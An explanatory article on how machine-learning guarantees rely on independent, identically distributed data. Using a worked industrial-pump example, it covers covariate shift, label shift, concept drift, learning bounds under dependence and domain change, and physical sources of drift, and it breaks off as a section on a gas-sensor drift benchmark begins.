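# Machine learning when the data distribution changes: the i.i.d. assumption and its failure in cyber-physical systems

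## What is the i.i.d. assumption, and what is a cyber-physical system?

Machine learning builds predictive rules from examples. A programmer who wants software to recognise handwritten digits collects thousands of labelled images and runs an algorithm that searches for a rule that fits them. The rule is useful only if it also works on digits outside the collection, which the collection alone cannot guarantee. The standard theory therefore assumes that every example, past or future, is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

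The i.i.d. assumption is reasonable for handwritten digits from many writers, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf note in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008). It is much less reasonable for data from a cyber-physical system, a machine in which software reads sensors and controls physical equipment, such as a car, a drone, a power grid or a water plant. Parts wear, the weather changes, each measurement resembles the one before it, and the software's commands alter what the sensors measure next.

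### A model that watches a pump

Suppose a factory moves hot water with a pump. Once a week, software records the temperature of the pump's bearing in degrees Celsius and its vibration in millimetres per second, and predicts whether the pump will fail in the next seven days. *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* (2025) describes similar models, which use sensor data from pumps at a petrochemical company in Qatar to predict abnormal behaviour minutes ahead.

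Each reading $x$ consists of a temperature and a vibration level, for example (82 °C, 3.1 mm/s). The outcome $y$ is 1 if the pump fails that week and 0 if it does not. The model is a function $f$ that turns a reading into a prediction. The records come from a distribution $P$, which fixes how often each combination of temperature, vibration and outcome occurs. Two weeks with identical readings can end differently because temperature and vibration do not fully describe a bearing's condition, so $P$ includes a failure probability $P(y=1 \mid x)$ for each reading. The theory allows $P$ to have any shape, and nobody knows $P$ when training begins.

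A loss function $\ell$ puts a price on each prediction. The simplest one charges 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model is its expected loss on new data from a stated distribution:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(y, f(x))].$$

The subscript matters, because the same model can have a low risk under one distribution and a high risk under another. Since $P$ is unknown, engineers cannot compute the risk. They can compute the average loss on the $n$ records they have, the empirical risk:

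$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, f(x_i)).$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model with the lowest empirical risk from a set of candidates. For the pump, the candidates might be all rules of the form "predict failure if vibration exceeds $c$", and ERM would mean choosing the value of $c$ that gives the lowest empirical risk.

Suppose the factory has 1,000 weekly records, ten of which ended in failure. A threshold of 6 mm/s catches eight of the ten failures and raises ten false alarms, so it makes twelve mistakes and has an empirical risk of 0.012. A rule that never predicts failure makes only ten mistakes, so its empirical risk is lower, at 0.010. The loss function is at fault because it weights a wrecked pump the same as a wasted inspection. If a missed failure has a loss of 50 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the empirical risk is 0.11 for the threshold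 rule and 0.5 for the rule that never predicts failure.

The records that ERM uses are the training data. Because a model can fit these records well by accident, careful engineers also set aside some records, called held-out data, and measure the model's loss on them. Deployment data are the readings that arrive once the model is in service. A good held-out score is evidence about deployment only to the extent that the held-out and deployment data come from the same distribution. Many papers call both "test data", which hides this assumption. For i.i.d. data, there are proofs of how close empirical risk is likely to be to risk.

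Training data can differ from deployment data even before any equipment has worn out. Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps*, had real sensor data from a large pump in a marine environment but so few documented failures that they injected synthetic fault signals. This is a sensible way to handle scarce failure data, but it means the engineers decided how many faults the data contained and wrote the rules that determined what those faults looked like.

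### Independence and identical distribution are separate assumptions

Write $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ for the $i$-th record and $P_i$ for its distribution. Independence means that no record carries information about another, so the joint probability is a product:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_n) = P_1(z_1)\,P_2(z_2)\cdots P_n(z_n).$$

Identical distribution means $P_1 = P_2 = \dots = P_n$. Ten throws of one loaded die are independent and identically distributed. If ten dice, some loaded and some fair, are thrown once each, the throws are independent but not identically distributed. Data from a pump can violate either condition while satisfying the other.

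Take a pump that has run for weeks at constant load in a room at constant temperature, with a sensor that records the bearing temperature $T$ every second. The readings fluctuate around 80 °C. Metal holds heat, so each reading stays close to the one before it, and a simple description would be

$$T_{k+1} - 80 = 0.99\,(T_k - 80) + e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is a small random disturbance, fresh each second and always of the same typical size. Nothing about this pump is changing. A reading from Monday morning and a reading from Thursday night have the same distribution. But the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.99, after a minute it is still about 0.55, and it takes five minutes to fall to 0.05. An hour's log holds 3,600 readings and far fewer separate pieces of evidence. This stream violates independence and nothing else.

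Readings from an ageing pump can be independent without being identically distributed. Suppose an inspector takes one vibration reading every few months. The average starts at 2 mm/s and wear raises it by 0.1 mm/s a month, so it reaches 5 mm/s after thirty months. The scatter around that average is unrelated from visit to visit, so a reading that is high for March doesn't help predict whether September's will be high for September. This independence requires wear to follow a fixed schedule. If bearings wear at unpredictable rates, a high reading in March suggests a fast-wearing bearing and therefore a high reading in September, so the readings are dependent as well. Most real pumps violate both conditions.

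The steady pump is an example of a stationary process. A process is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time, meaning that any block of consecutive readings has the same joint distribution as an equally long block at any other time. Every i.i.d. sequence is stationary, but a stationary sequence need not be i.i.d. For example, if the temperature sensor jams at whatever value it happens to show and repeats that value for a year, every reading equals the first. The sequence is stationary, but the readings are not independent, and all thirty million of them contain only as much information as one.

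Von Luxburg and Schölkopf rightly list independent sampling and a fixed distribution as two separate assumptions. A time series can have a fixed distribution, as the steady pump's log does, so their remark that this assumption would not hold for time series is too strong if taken literally. A forecaster cares about the distribution of the next reading given the latest one, and this conditional distribution changes every second even when the process as a whole does not. After a reading of 83 °C, the next will centre on 82.97 °C, and after 78 °C, on 78.02 °C.

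### The loop in a cyber-physical system

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) defines these systems as ones that "integrate computation, communication, sensing, and actuation with physical systems" to perform time-sensitive functions. A system needs only a flow of decisions and either a flow of measurements from the physical world or a flow of actions into it, so the pump monitor counts even if it only emails a technician.

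The fuller case has both flows, and they form a loop. At time step $k$ the pump has a true state $s_k$: its temperature, its flow rate, the condition of its bearing. Sensors turn the state into a measurement $o_k$. Software turns recent measurements into an estimate $\hat{s}_k$ of the state, compares it with a target $r_k$ such as a required flow rate, and decides on a command $u_k$, say a motor speed. The motor is the actuator, the part that carries the command out. The physical process responds, and the sensors measure again. In equations adapted from Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of fault tolerance in cyber-physical systems:

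$$o_k = h(s_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(\hat{s}_k, r_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = g(s_k, u_k, w_k).$$

Here $v_k$ is measurement noise, $w_k$ is an outside disturbance such as a surge of hotter water, and the functions $h$, $\pi$ and $g$ stand for the sensor, the decision rule and the physics. A learned model can do the estimating or serve as the decision rule $\pi$.

The equations show fairly clearly why the data are unlikely to be i.i.d. The next state depends on the current one, so successive measurements are related even in a new machine. Bulusu notes that industrial pumps, valves and sensors gradually degrade. If the pump or its sensor degrades, $g$ or $h$ changes, and so does the distribution of measurements. The next state also depends on $u_k$, so the software's decisions affect its later data. Engineers call this a closed loop. Even the monitor that only sends emails can close the loop, if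 the technician reads the warning and replaces the bearing.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution behind the training data and the one a model meets in use: $P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, call it dataset shift. The common types come from splitting the joint distribution in one of two ways,

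$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y),$$

and asking which factor has changed.

**Covariate shift** occurs when the distribution of the inputs, $P(x)$, changes but $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, if the factory wins a large order and runs the pump harder, the bearing spends more weeks at 90 °C. A bearing at 90 °C with a given vibration is still as likely to fail as before. A model can still do worse, because it may have been trained on only a few records at 90 °C.

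**Label shift** is a change in how often each outcome occurs, so $P(y)$ changes while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. The factory buys a batch of pumps with a casting defect, and failures rise from ten per thousand weeks to fifty. Pumps about to fail look the same as before, and so do healthy ones. Under the old failure rate, the 6 mm/s threshold raised eighteen alarms per thousand weeks, of which eight (44%) were genuine. Under the new rate, it raises about fifty, of which forty (about 80%) are genuine. Label shift therefore usually changes $P(y \mid x)$ as well. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, among others, call it prior probability shift, and Tasche (2023) treats the two names as synonyms.

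**Concept drift** is a change over time in the relation between input and output, meaning that $P_t(y \mid x) \neq P_{t'}(y \mid x)$ for two times $t$ and $t'$. For example, after a maintenance crew fits a tougher type of bearing, a vibration of 6 mm/s that used to precede failure becomes harmless. The vibration readings may look the same as before, even though the old rule for predicting failure is now wrong.

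These types are harder to separate in a real plant than in theory. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems in which the inputs cause the output, and label shift for problems in which the output causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. The pump fits both descriptions, since heat helps cause failure while vibration is largely a symptom of existing damage. An analyst also can't identify the type of shift from readings without outcomes. If vibration runs higher this year, the cause could be harder use of healthy pumps or a larger share of failing ones. Tasche points out that, in general, different joint distributions of inputs and labels can match the same observed inputs perfectly, so an analyst has to assume some constraint before estimating how common each class has become.

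The type of shift can depend on which sensors the factory has. Suppose grit in the water both shakes the pump and damages it, and the water becomes grittier. If a sensor measures grit, the probability of failure for given readings stays the same, so this is covariate shift. If no sensor measures it, the same vibration now goes with a different probability of failure, so this is concept drift. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, prove a general version of this for any hidden common cause of an input and the output.

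Two factors can also change together. A replacement sensor that reads 1.5 mm/s too low changes both the distribution of readings and what each reading implies. Moreno-Torres and colleagues left out such combined cases, partly because they thought them rarer and partly because they considered them impossible to solve at the time. These cases seem unlikely to be rarer in machinery, where one badly calibrated sensor can change both factors.

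"Concept drift" has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, it is any change over time in the joint distribution $P(x,y)$. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way, and Barboza and colleagues report that most existing definitions do too. Authors who use the broad sense call a change in $P(y \mid x)$ "real" drift and a change in $P(x)$ "virtual" drift. In the narrow sense, concept drift is only a change in $P(y \mid x)$. Some texts use both senses. For example, *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) gives the narrow definition in symbols, then a few lines later counts virtual drift as a kind of concept drift. The narrow sense is more useful because "distribution shift" already names the broad idea.

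### Abrupt, gradual and recurring change

Shifts also differ in their timing. An abrupt change happens at once. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a technician replacing a sensor with one that has a different calibration. Slow wear in a sensor or bearing is a gradual change in the everyday sense, but specialists often call this pattern incremental and keep "gradual" for a period in which an old and a new distribution alternate. A factory would produce that alternation if it tried a new lubricant on one pump run in ten, then on half of them, then on all.

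In recurring change, an earlier distribution returns. *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on generating artificial drifting data, describes this kind of change as cyclic. For example, the pump's water is warmer every summer and cooler every winter. Whether this seasonal change counts as a shift depends on the training data. July's distribution is unfamiliar to a model trained only on January's records, but three full years of records would already include data from earlier Julys.

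Gama and colleagues class a single strange value as an outlier, not as one of these changes. If someone knocks the sensor and it records 30 mm/s once, the model needs no adjustment. But when such a reading arrives, it can look exactly like the first one after an abrupt change.

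## What do classical learning guarantees take from the assumption?

Classical learning theory bounds the gap between a model's empirical risk, which an engineer can compute, and its risk, which the engineer needs to know. When the set of candidate models is finite, the proof is short and uses independence and identical distribution at different steps, so we can drop either one and see what still holds.

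### The guarantee for a finite set of models

Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in *A framework for supervised learning*, prove the result for the loss function that charges 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Begin with a single model $f$, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and write $L_i$ for its loss on record $i$. If every record comes from the distribution $P$ that will also produce the deployment data, then each $L_i$ has expectation $R_P(f)$, and so does their average:

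$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}(f)] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[L_i] = R_P(f).$$

This step uses identical distribution. It makes the empirical risk correct on average, but any particular set of records could still be far off.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far. Let $Z_i = L_i - \mathbb{E}[L_i]$ be the amount by which the loss on record $i$ exceeds its expectation. For any $s > 0$,

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_i Z_i \ge n\varepsilon\Big) \le e^{-sn\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i e^{sZ_i}\Big] = e^{-sn\varepsilon}\prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{sZ_i}\big] \le e^{-sn\varepsilon + ns^2/8}.$$

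The opening inequality is Markov's: a non-negative quantity with mean $\mu$ reaches a level $a$ with probability at most $\mu/a$. The equality in the middle uses independence, which lets the expectation of a product become a product of expectations. The final inequality is a lemma of Hoeffding's about quantities confined to an interval of length 1. Setting $s = 4\varepsilon$ makes the right-hand side $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same argument covers errors in the other direction, so

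$$\Pr\big(|\hat{R}(f) - R_P(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Bloch and colleagues also use identical distribution to turn the product into an $n$-th power, but that only simplifies the algebra. Independent records from changing distributions still have an average loss close to its expectation. But this expectation is then an average of risks under past distributions, which may differ from the risk in deployment.

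Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 10,000 records and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.014.

This isn't yet a guarantee for ERM, which uses the data to pick a model. Sutherland (2025) points out in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* that the chosen model's losses on the training records are not independent, even when the records are, because the choice depended on every record. Among a million useless models, a few will fit the records well by luck, and ERM will pick one of those.

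The remedy is to make the guarantee hold for every candidate at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact called the union bound. For $M$ models, the probability that any of them has an empirical risk at least $\varepsilon$ away from its risk is therefore at most $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the set satisfies

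$$|\hat{R}(f) - R_P(f)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $M$ = 1,000,000, $\delta$ = 0.05 and $n$ = 10,000, the margin is about 0.03. This is only a little more than twice the margin for a single candidate, because $M$ enters through its logarithm. The guarantee also implies that the model ERM selects has a risk at most two margins, about 0.06, above that of the best model in the set.

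The pump example from the previous section shows how weak the guarantee can be on a small problem, even when every assumption holds. With 1,000 weekly records and a hundred candidate thresholds, the margin is about 0.064, while the two rules being compared had empirical risks of 0.010 and 0.012. If a missed failure has a loss of 50, losses range from 0 to 50 and the margin grows fifty-fold to about 3.2, compared with an empirical risk of 0.11.

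### Infinite sets and VC dimension

A vibration threshold can be any number, so the set of threshold rules is infinite and a bound that depends on $\ln M$ gives no guarantee. Storing models on a computer makes the set finite, but it can still be very large. Sutherland gives the example of a 100-megabyte neural network, which has 800 million bits and so up to $2^{800{,}000{,}000}$ versions. For this network, the bound requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee a risk within 0.2 of the best with a probability of only one half. The union bound is loose here because it treats two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one parameter as if their errors were unrelated.

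A better count treats two models as the same if they label the data identically. Thresholds can divide 1,000 vibration readings into "fail" and "safe" in at most 1,001 ways, however many thresholds there are. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension builds on this idea and is the size of the largest set of points that the models can label in every possible way. For threshold rules it is 1, since no threshold can label the lower of two readings "fail" and the higher one "safe". For rules that use a straight line to divide a chart of temperature and vibration, it is 3.

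*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a standard form of the resulting bound. For i.i.d. data and models of VC dimension $d$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$R_P(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{4}{n}\left(d\ln\frac{2en}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The term $d\ln(2en/d)$ replaces $\ln M$. For the straight-line rules with 10,000 records, the margin is about 0.12. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. The survey's counterexample is a family of sine waves whose only parameter is frequency. A wave with a high enough frequency can fit any labelling of suitably placed points, so the VC dimension is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee at any sample size.

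### Dependent readings from a fixed distribution

If the distribution stays fixed but the readings depend on one another, as in the log of the steady pump, the empirical risk is still correct on average, because that step didn't use independence. But the expectation of the product no longer splits into the product of the expectations. When one reading is unusually high, the next few probably are too, so errors cancel more slowly.

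For a first-order autoregressive series, in which each deviation from the mean is $\varphi$ times the previous one plus fresh noise, it is possible to say how slowly. From the exact variance of the series' average, which *T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018) derives, a long log of $n$ readings estimates the mean about as precisely as

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}$$

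independent ones. This is the effective sample size. At $\varphi = 0.9$, 10,000 readings count as about 526. The steady pump had $\varphi = 0.99$, so its hourly log of 3,600 readings counts as about 18. Experimenters can use the formula in reverse to choose how much data to collect. In *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025), 2,000 effective observations take 3,000 readings at a correlation of 0.2 and 18,000 at 0.8.

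Replacing 10,000 with 526 in the margin for a million models raises it from 0.03 to about 0.13. At $\varphi = 0.99$, the margin would be about 0.42, which is nearly useless for a loss between 0 and 1. This substitution is an illustration, not a theorem, because the formula describes the variance of an average reading, whereas the guarantee concerns rare, large errors in the average losses of a million models. Losses also have their own correlations, and the effect of dependence varies considerably with the quantity being averaged. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) considers the product of two independent series, both with $\varphi = 0.9$. Dependence multiplies the variance of the average product by 9.53, compared with 19 for the average of a single series, so 10,000 readings would count as about 1,050.

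### Mixing and blocking

A theorem needs a condition on how quickly dependence on the past fades, and the usual one is $\beta$-mixing. The coefficient $\beta(k)$ measures how much knowing the history so far changes the distribution of all readings from $k$ steps ahead onwards. It is the average distance between the distributions with and without that history, on a scale from 0 to 1. A process is $\beta$-mixing if $\beta(k)$ falls to zero as $k$ grows. In many simple processes it falls exponentially. For instance, *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a bound of the form $C|\lambda_2|^k$ for a Markov chain, whose next state depends only on its current one. Here $\lambda_2$ is computed from the chain's switching probabilities.

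Bin Yu's blocking argument of 1994 uses mixing to recover the i.i.d. proof. In a simple version, an analyst keeps every $k$-th reading, which leaves $m = \lfloor n/k \rfloor$ of them. These are nearly independent, so the analyst replaces them on paper with truly independent readings from the same distribution. The swap changes the probability of any event by at most $(m-1)\beta(k)$. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then apply as before, and the probability that some model misses by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

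$$2Me^{-2m\varepsilon^2} + (m-1)\,\beta(k).$$

A wide spacing makes the second term small but leaves few readings for the first. For a series with $\varphi = 0.9$ and normally distributed noise, $\beta(k)$ is roughly $0.9^k/\pi$. Keeping one reading in 75 leaves 133 of the 10,000, and the margin for a million models at $\delta = 0.05$ is then about 0.26. This is twice the illustrative figure of 0.13, but unlike that figure it is proven. *SkillWrapper* (2025) applies the same steps to a robot that learns the effects of its skills. The robot keeps its data-collection strategy fixed within each episode, so the mixing assumption only has to hold for one episode at a time.

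### Current results on learning from one trajectory

Most guarantees for a single trajectory (one continuous log from one system) still assume mixing. The mixing time is how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its past. According to *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025), blocking uses only one reading per mixing time, so the error rates in these guarantees are typically worse than the i.i.d. rates by a factor of the mixing time.

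In *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024) argue that this loss is usually too pessimistic. Dividing the sample size by $k$ would be right for a log that repeated every reading $k$ times, but real logs are rarely that redundant. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound in both cases because it uses only the range of the losses. Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance. With it, Ziemann and colleagues proved that, for squared error, slow mixing affects only a smaller term that shrinks faster as data accumulate. Past a minimum log length, called the burn-in, the main term depends on the size of the model set and the variance of the noise, which includes the effect of any correlation in the noise. The result also requires that a model close to the best one on average can't be far wrong on rare inputs, which holds for finite sets of models and for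 many kinds of regression.

*Physics-informed learning under mixing* (2025) likewise confines the effect of dependence to the burn-in, for models trained with a penalty for departing from known physics. If that physics is correct, the error falls in proportion to $1/T$ for $T$ observations, as it would for independent data. This seems promising for machinery, where engineers often know the governing equations, although the burn-in can be long if the process is slow.

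Some results don't require mixing. Shalizi's *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009), an annotated bibliography last updated in 2026, includes a theorem by Adams and Nobel for ergodic processes, in which averages over one long run converge to the true expectations. A finite VC dimension guarantees that empirical risks eventually approach true risks in any such process, though the convergence may be arbitrarily slow. The jammed sensor from the previous section is stationary but not ergodic, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Other work proves definite rates for particular kinds of model. *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models from a Glauber Trajectory Without Mixing* (2026) proves that an algorithm can recover the direct links between variables in a network from a single log in which the variables update one at a time. The paper says that the constants in its analysis rule out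 practical use and probably can't be improved much.

Rosasco notes in *Sequential prediction as learning dynamical systems* that taking data from many separate trajectories restores independence, but calls this "not very practical". A manufacturer with 500 pumps running in unrelated places could take one reading from each, but a plant with a single pump has only one trajectory to sample.

### Independent records from a different distribution

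Suppose instead that the records are independent but the distribution changes from a source, $S$, in training to a target, $T$, in use. Hoeffding's inequality still bounds the likely gap between the empirical risk and $R_S(f)$, the risk under the source, but the engineer needs to know $R_T(f)$, the risk under the target.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, connect the two for yes-or-no predictions. For every model $f$ in the set,

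$$R_T(f) \le R_S(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The distance $d(S,T)$ depends on where pairs of candidate models disagree:

$$d(S,T) = 2\sup_{f,f'}\big|\Pr_S(f(x)\ne f'(x)) - \Pr_T(f(x)\ne f'(x))\big|.$$

Thresholds of 5 and 7 mm/s, for example, disagree only on readings between those values. If 5% of readings fell there in training and 25% do in use, $d(S,T)$ is at least 0.4 and adds at least 0.2 to the bound. Changes that don't affect how often any pair of candidates disagrees, such as a shift in temperature alone when every rule uses only vibration, add nothing to the distance.

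An engineer can estimate the distance without knowing any outcomes in the target by training a classifier to tell old readings from new ones. The distance is near zero if the best classifier of the right kind does no better than guessing, and it reaches its maximum of 2 if that classifier makes no errors.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $R_S(f) + R_T(f)$ that any single model achieves. It is small if one model works well in both settings. In the earlier example of the tougher bearings, no threshold suits both periods, so $\lambda$ is large. Estimating $\lambda$ normally requires outcomes from the target, which the engineer lacks.

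To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. If $f$ is wrong on a target input, then either $f^*$ is wrong there too or the two models disagree. So $R_T(f)$ is at most $R_T(f^*)$ plus the rate at which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree under $T$. By the definition of the distance, this rate exceeds their disagreement rate under $S$ by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$. Under $S$, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most $R_S(f) + R_S(f^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. It covers a single change from one fixed distribution to another. Continuing drift and data altered by the learner's own decisions need separate treatment.

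### When no method can work

Without some link between source and target, no learning method can be guaranteed to succeed. Suppose the pumps in two factories have always vibrated below 5 mm/s and never failed. Both factories then increase the load on their pumps, and every new reading is above 5 mm/s. In factory A these readings precede failure, and in factory B they are harmless. The old records and the new readings are the same in both factories, so a method that sees only this data will produce the same model for both. Each prediction the model makes about a new reading is right in one factory and wrong in the other. Its error rates on the new readings in the two factories therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

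This failure occurs under pure covariate shift, because the relation between vibration and failure has not changed in either factory. Each factory has a threshold rule that is perfect both before and after the change, so $\lambda = 0$, and only the distance is large.

A small distance isn't enough either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example, also described in the survey, that can be adapted to pump readings. Suppose a sensor reports vibration in hundredths of a millimetre per second. In the training data, every reading ends in an odd digit and no pump fails. Later, every reading ends in an even digit and every pump fails. Any range of vibration contains nearly the same share of readings in both periods, so the distance for threshold rules is tiny. No reading occurs in both periods, so the data are consistent with covariate shift.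 Yet a threshold fitted to the old records is wrong about every later reading, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. Ben David and colleagues proved more generally that, without labelled target data, no method is guaranteed to succeed when covariate shift is combined with only one of the other two conditions, a small distance or a small $\lambda$.

An engineer could rightly object that whether the last digit is odd has no effect on the bearings, but that is an extra assumption about physics, which can't be inferred from the records alone. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions the required number of samples can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of those samples can be unlabelled.

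The same gap in knowledge undermines the popular remedy of giving more weight to training records that resemble the new inputs. Suppose source readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. Among rules that predict 1 below a threshold and 0 above it, the best for the source has its threshold at 0.7 and errs only above 0.9. Suppose also that every target reading lies above 0.9. If the old relation still holds, the source rule is always wrong on the target and reweighting corrects it completely. But if outcomes above 0.9 have switched to 0, the source rule is always right and reweighting makes it always wrong. Without target outcomes, the engineer can't tell which case applies. Another common approach trains a neural network to represent source and target inputs so that they look alike. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain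 Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which the representations match and the source error is low, but the model still isn't guaranteed to work on the target.

Labelled target records resolve this problem, and the theory also suggests when to discard the source records. According to the survey's account of Ben-David and colleagues' analysis, source records stop helping once the number of labelled target records exceeds roughly the VC dimension divided by the square of the mismatch. The mismatch is half the distance plus $\lambda$. For the straight-line rules and a mismatch of 0.2, the threshold is 75 records. A factory would be unwise to take that figure literally, because at ten failures per thousand weeks, 75 weekly records would contain less than one failure on average.

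### Why a held-out set misses the change

Held-out records from the training period are further draws from $S$. Since they were not used to choose the model, the single-model form of Hoeffding's inequality applies, and a score on 1,000 i.i.d. held-out records is within about 0.043 of $R_S(f)$ with 95% probability. More such records would narrow that margin but add no information about $T$. In the two-factory example, a model that never predicts failure has a perfect held-out score in both factories but later misses every failure in factory A.

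Correlated readings make a random split even worse. If an engineer holds out a random tenth of the steady pump's log, almost every held-out reading has a training reading one second away. A model can score well by memorising the log, without learning anything that would help next month.

Holding out the later part of the log avoids most of this overlap. Rosasco describes the usual practice as fitting on the first half of a trajectory and testing on the second. For the ageing pump's thirty-month log, the engineer would fit the model on the first half, when average vibration rises from 2 to 3.5 mm/s, and test it on the second, when the average rises from 3.5 to 5 mm/s. This test can show whether wear that has already happened harms the model's predictions. After month thirty the average passes 5 mm/s, and the test has no readings from a pump that worn.

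## Where does the assumption fail in physical systems, and at what cost?

Old records can't show how a machine will behave when it is more worn than it has ever been. Engineers can still anticipate many changes from what they know about the equipment and its surroundings. Sensors age, parts wear, the weather changes, owners put machines to new uses, programmers update the software, and people adapt to the machine. These changes cause different types of shift, and the type affects how much of the old training data remains useful.

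### The physical sources of change

A sensor can change while the thing it measures stays the same. *Real-Time Correction and Long-Term Drift Compensation in MOS Gas Sensor Arrays* lists ageing, fouling by the samples, changes in the surroundings and unstable electronics among the causes of this drift. In the equations for the control loop, the sensor function $h$ changes but the physics $g$ does not. If a vibration sensor loses a tenth of its sensitivity, a bearing that vibrates at 6 mm/s gives a reading of 5.4 mm/s. Both $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ change, as they did with the replacement sensor that read too low.

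Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) model sensor drift as covariate shift in *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*. They assume that the relation between input and output is stable once the readings are corrected, which is reasonable only if the correction recovers the true values.

Recalibration causes an abrupt shift in the opposite direction. If engineers retrained the pump model on readings from the weakened sensor, the model now treats a reading of 5.4 mm/s as a sign of a bearing vibrating at 6 mm/s. Once a technician recalibrates the sensor, the model will rate a bearing that really is vibrating at 5.4 mm/s as worse than it is.

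Slow ageing is easier to correct than sudden damage. *PEDOT:PSS for Printed Flexible Sensors*, a review of sensors printed from a conducting polymer, points out that methods for tracking smooth drift also treat the sudden change in signal from a cracked sensor or a loose electrode as drift, and so return a plausible but wrong value. The review also distinguishes drift in one device from differences between supposedly identical devices. A model trained on one pump's sensor can fail on the next pump even if both sensors are new.

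Mechanical wear changes the physics $g$, and the type of shift depends on what the model predicts. For the pump monitor, wear pushes vibration into a range with few training records. This is covariate shift if temperature and vibration capture everything about the wear that matters for failure. A drone's flight software might instead predict acceleration from motor speed. A chipped propeller that gives 10% less thrust at the same speed changes the relation between input and output, which is concept drift. Repairs undo wear abruptly, and a new bearing can bring a pump's vibration from 5 mm/s back to 2 mm/s in an afternoon.

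Weather and season mainly change the inputs. For a model that forecasts electricity demand from temperature and was trained only on mild summers, a heatwave is covariate shift as long as households respond to each temperature as they did before. If many households have since bought air conditioners, demand on a 35 °C afternoon is higher than it used to be, and the shift also includes concept drift. Ordinary seasons return every year, but floods and wildfire smoke can be so rare that several years of records contain few examples.

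A new operating regime begins when the owner uses the machine differently, for example by running a pump at a higher load or sending a taxi fleet onto freeways. The change is usually abrupt and planned, so engineers know when it will happen. It is often covariate shift, but a model can still fail if the new inputs lie outside the old range, as the example of the two factories showed.

Software updates can shift the data distribution even if nothing outside the machine changes. Driving software typically has a perception component that locates objects, a prediction component that forecasts their movements, and a planner that chooses what the car does. If engineers replace the prediction component, the planner receives different inputs on the same streets. More accurate predictions can make the car drive worse if the planner's rules worked only with the old predictions.

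People change their behaviour too. If drivers learn that robotaxis always brake for anyone who cuts in, more of them may do it. A car in the next lane is then more likely to enter the same gap in traffic, so the prediction component is subject to concept drift that the robotaxis' own behaviour helped to cause. In a factory, technicians who have seen too many false alarms may stop inspecting pumps after a warning. They would then record fewer faults even though the pumps had not changed.

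### Three years of readings from one sensor array

In *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012), Vergara and colleagues created a benchmark that researchers still use to measure how much sensor drift degrades classification. They recorded how one array of 16 metal-oxide sensors responded to six gases over three years. Each sensor's electrical resistance changes when a gas reacts with its heated surface, and a classifier can identify the gas from the pattern across the array.

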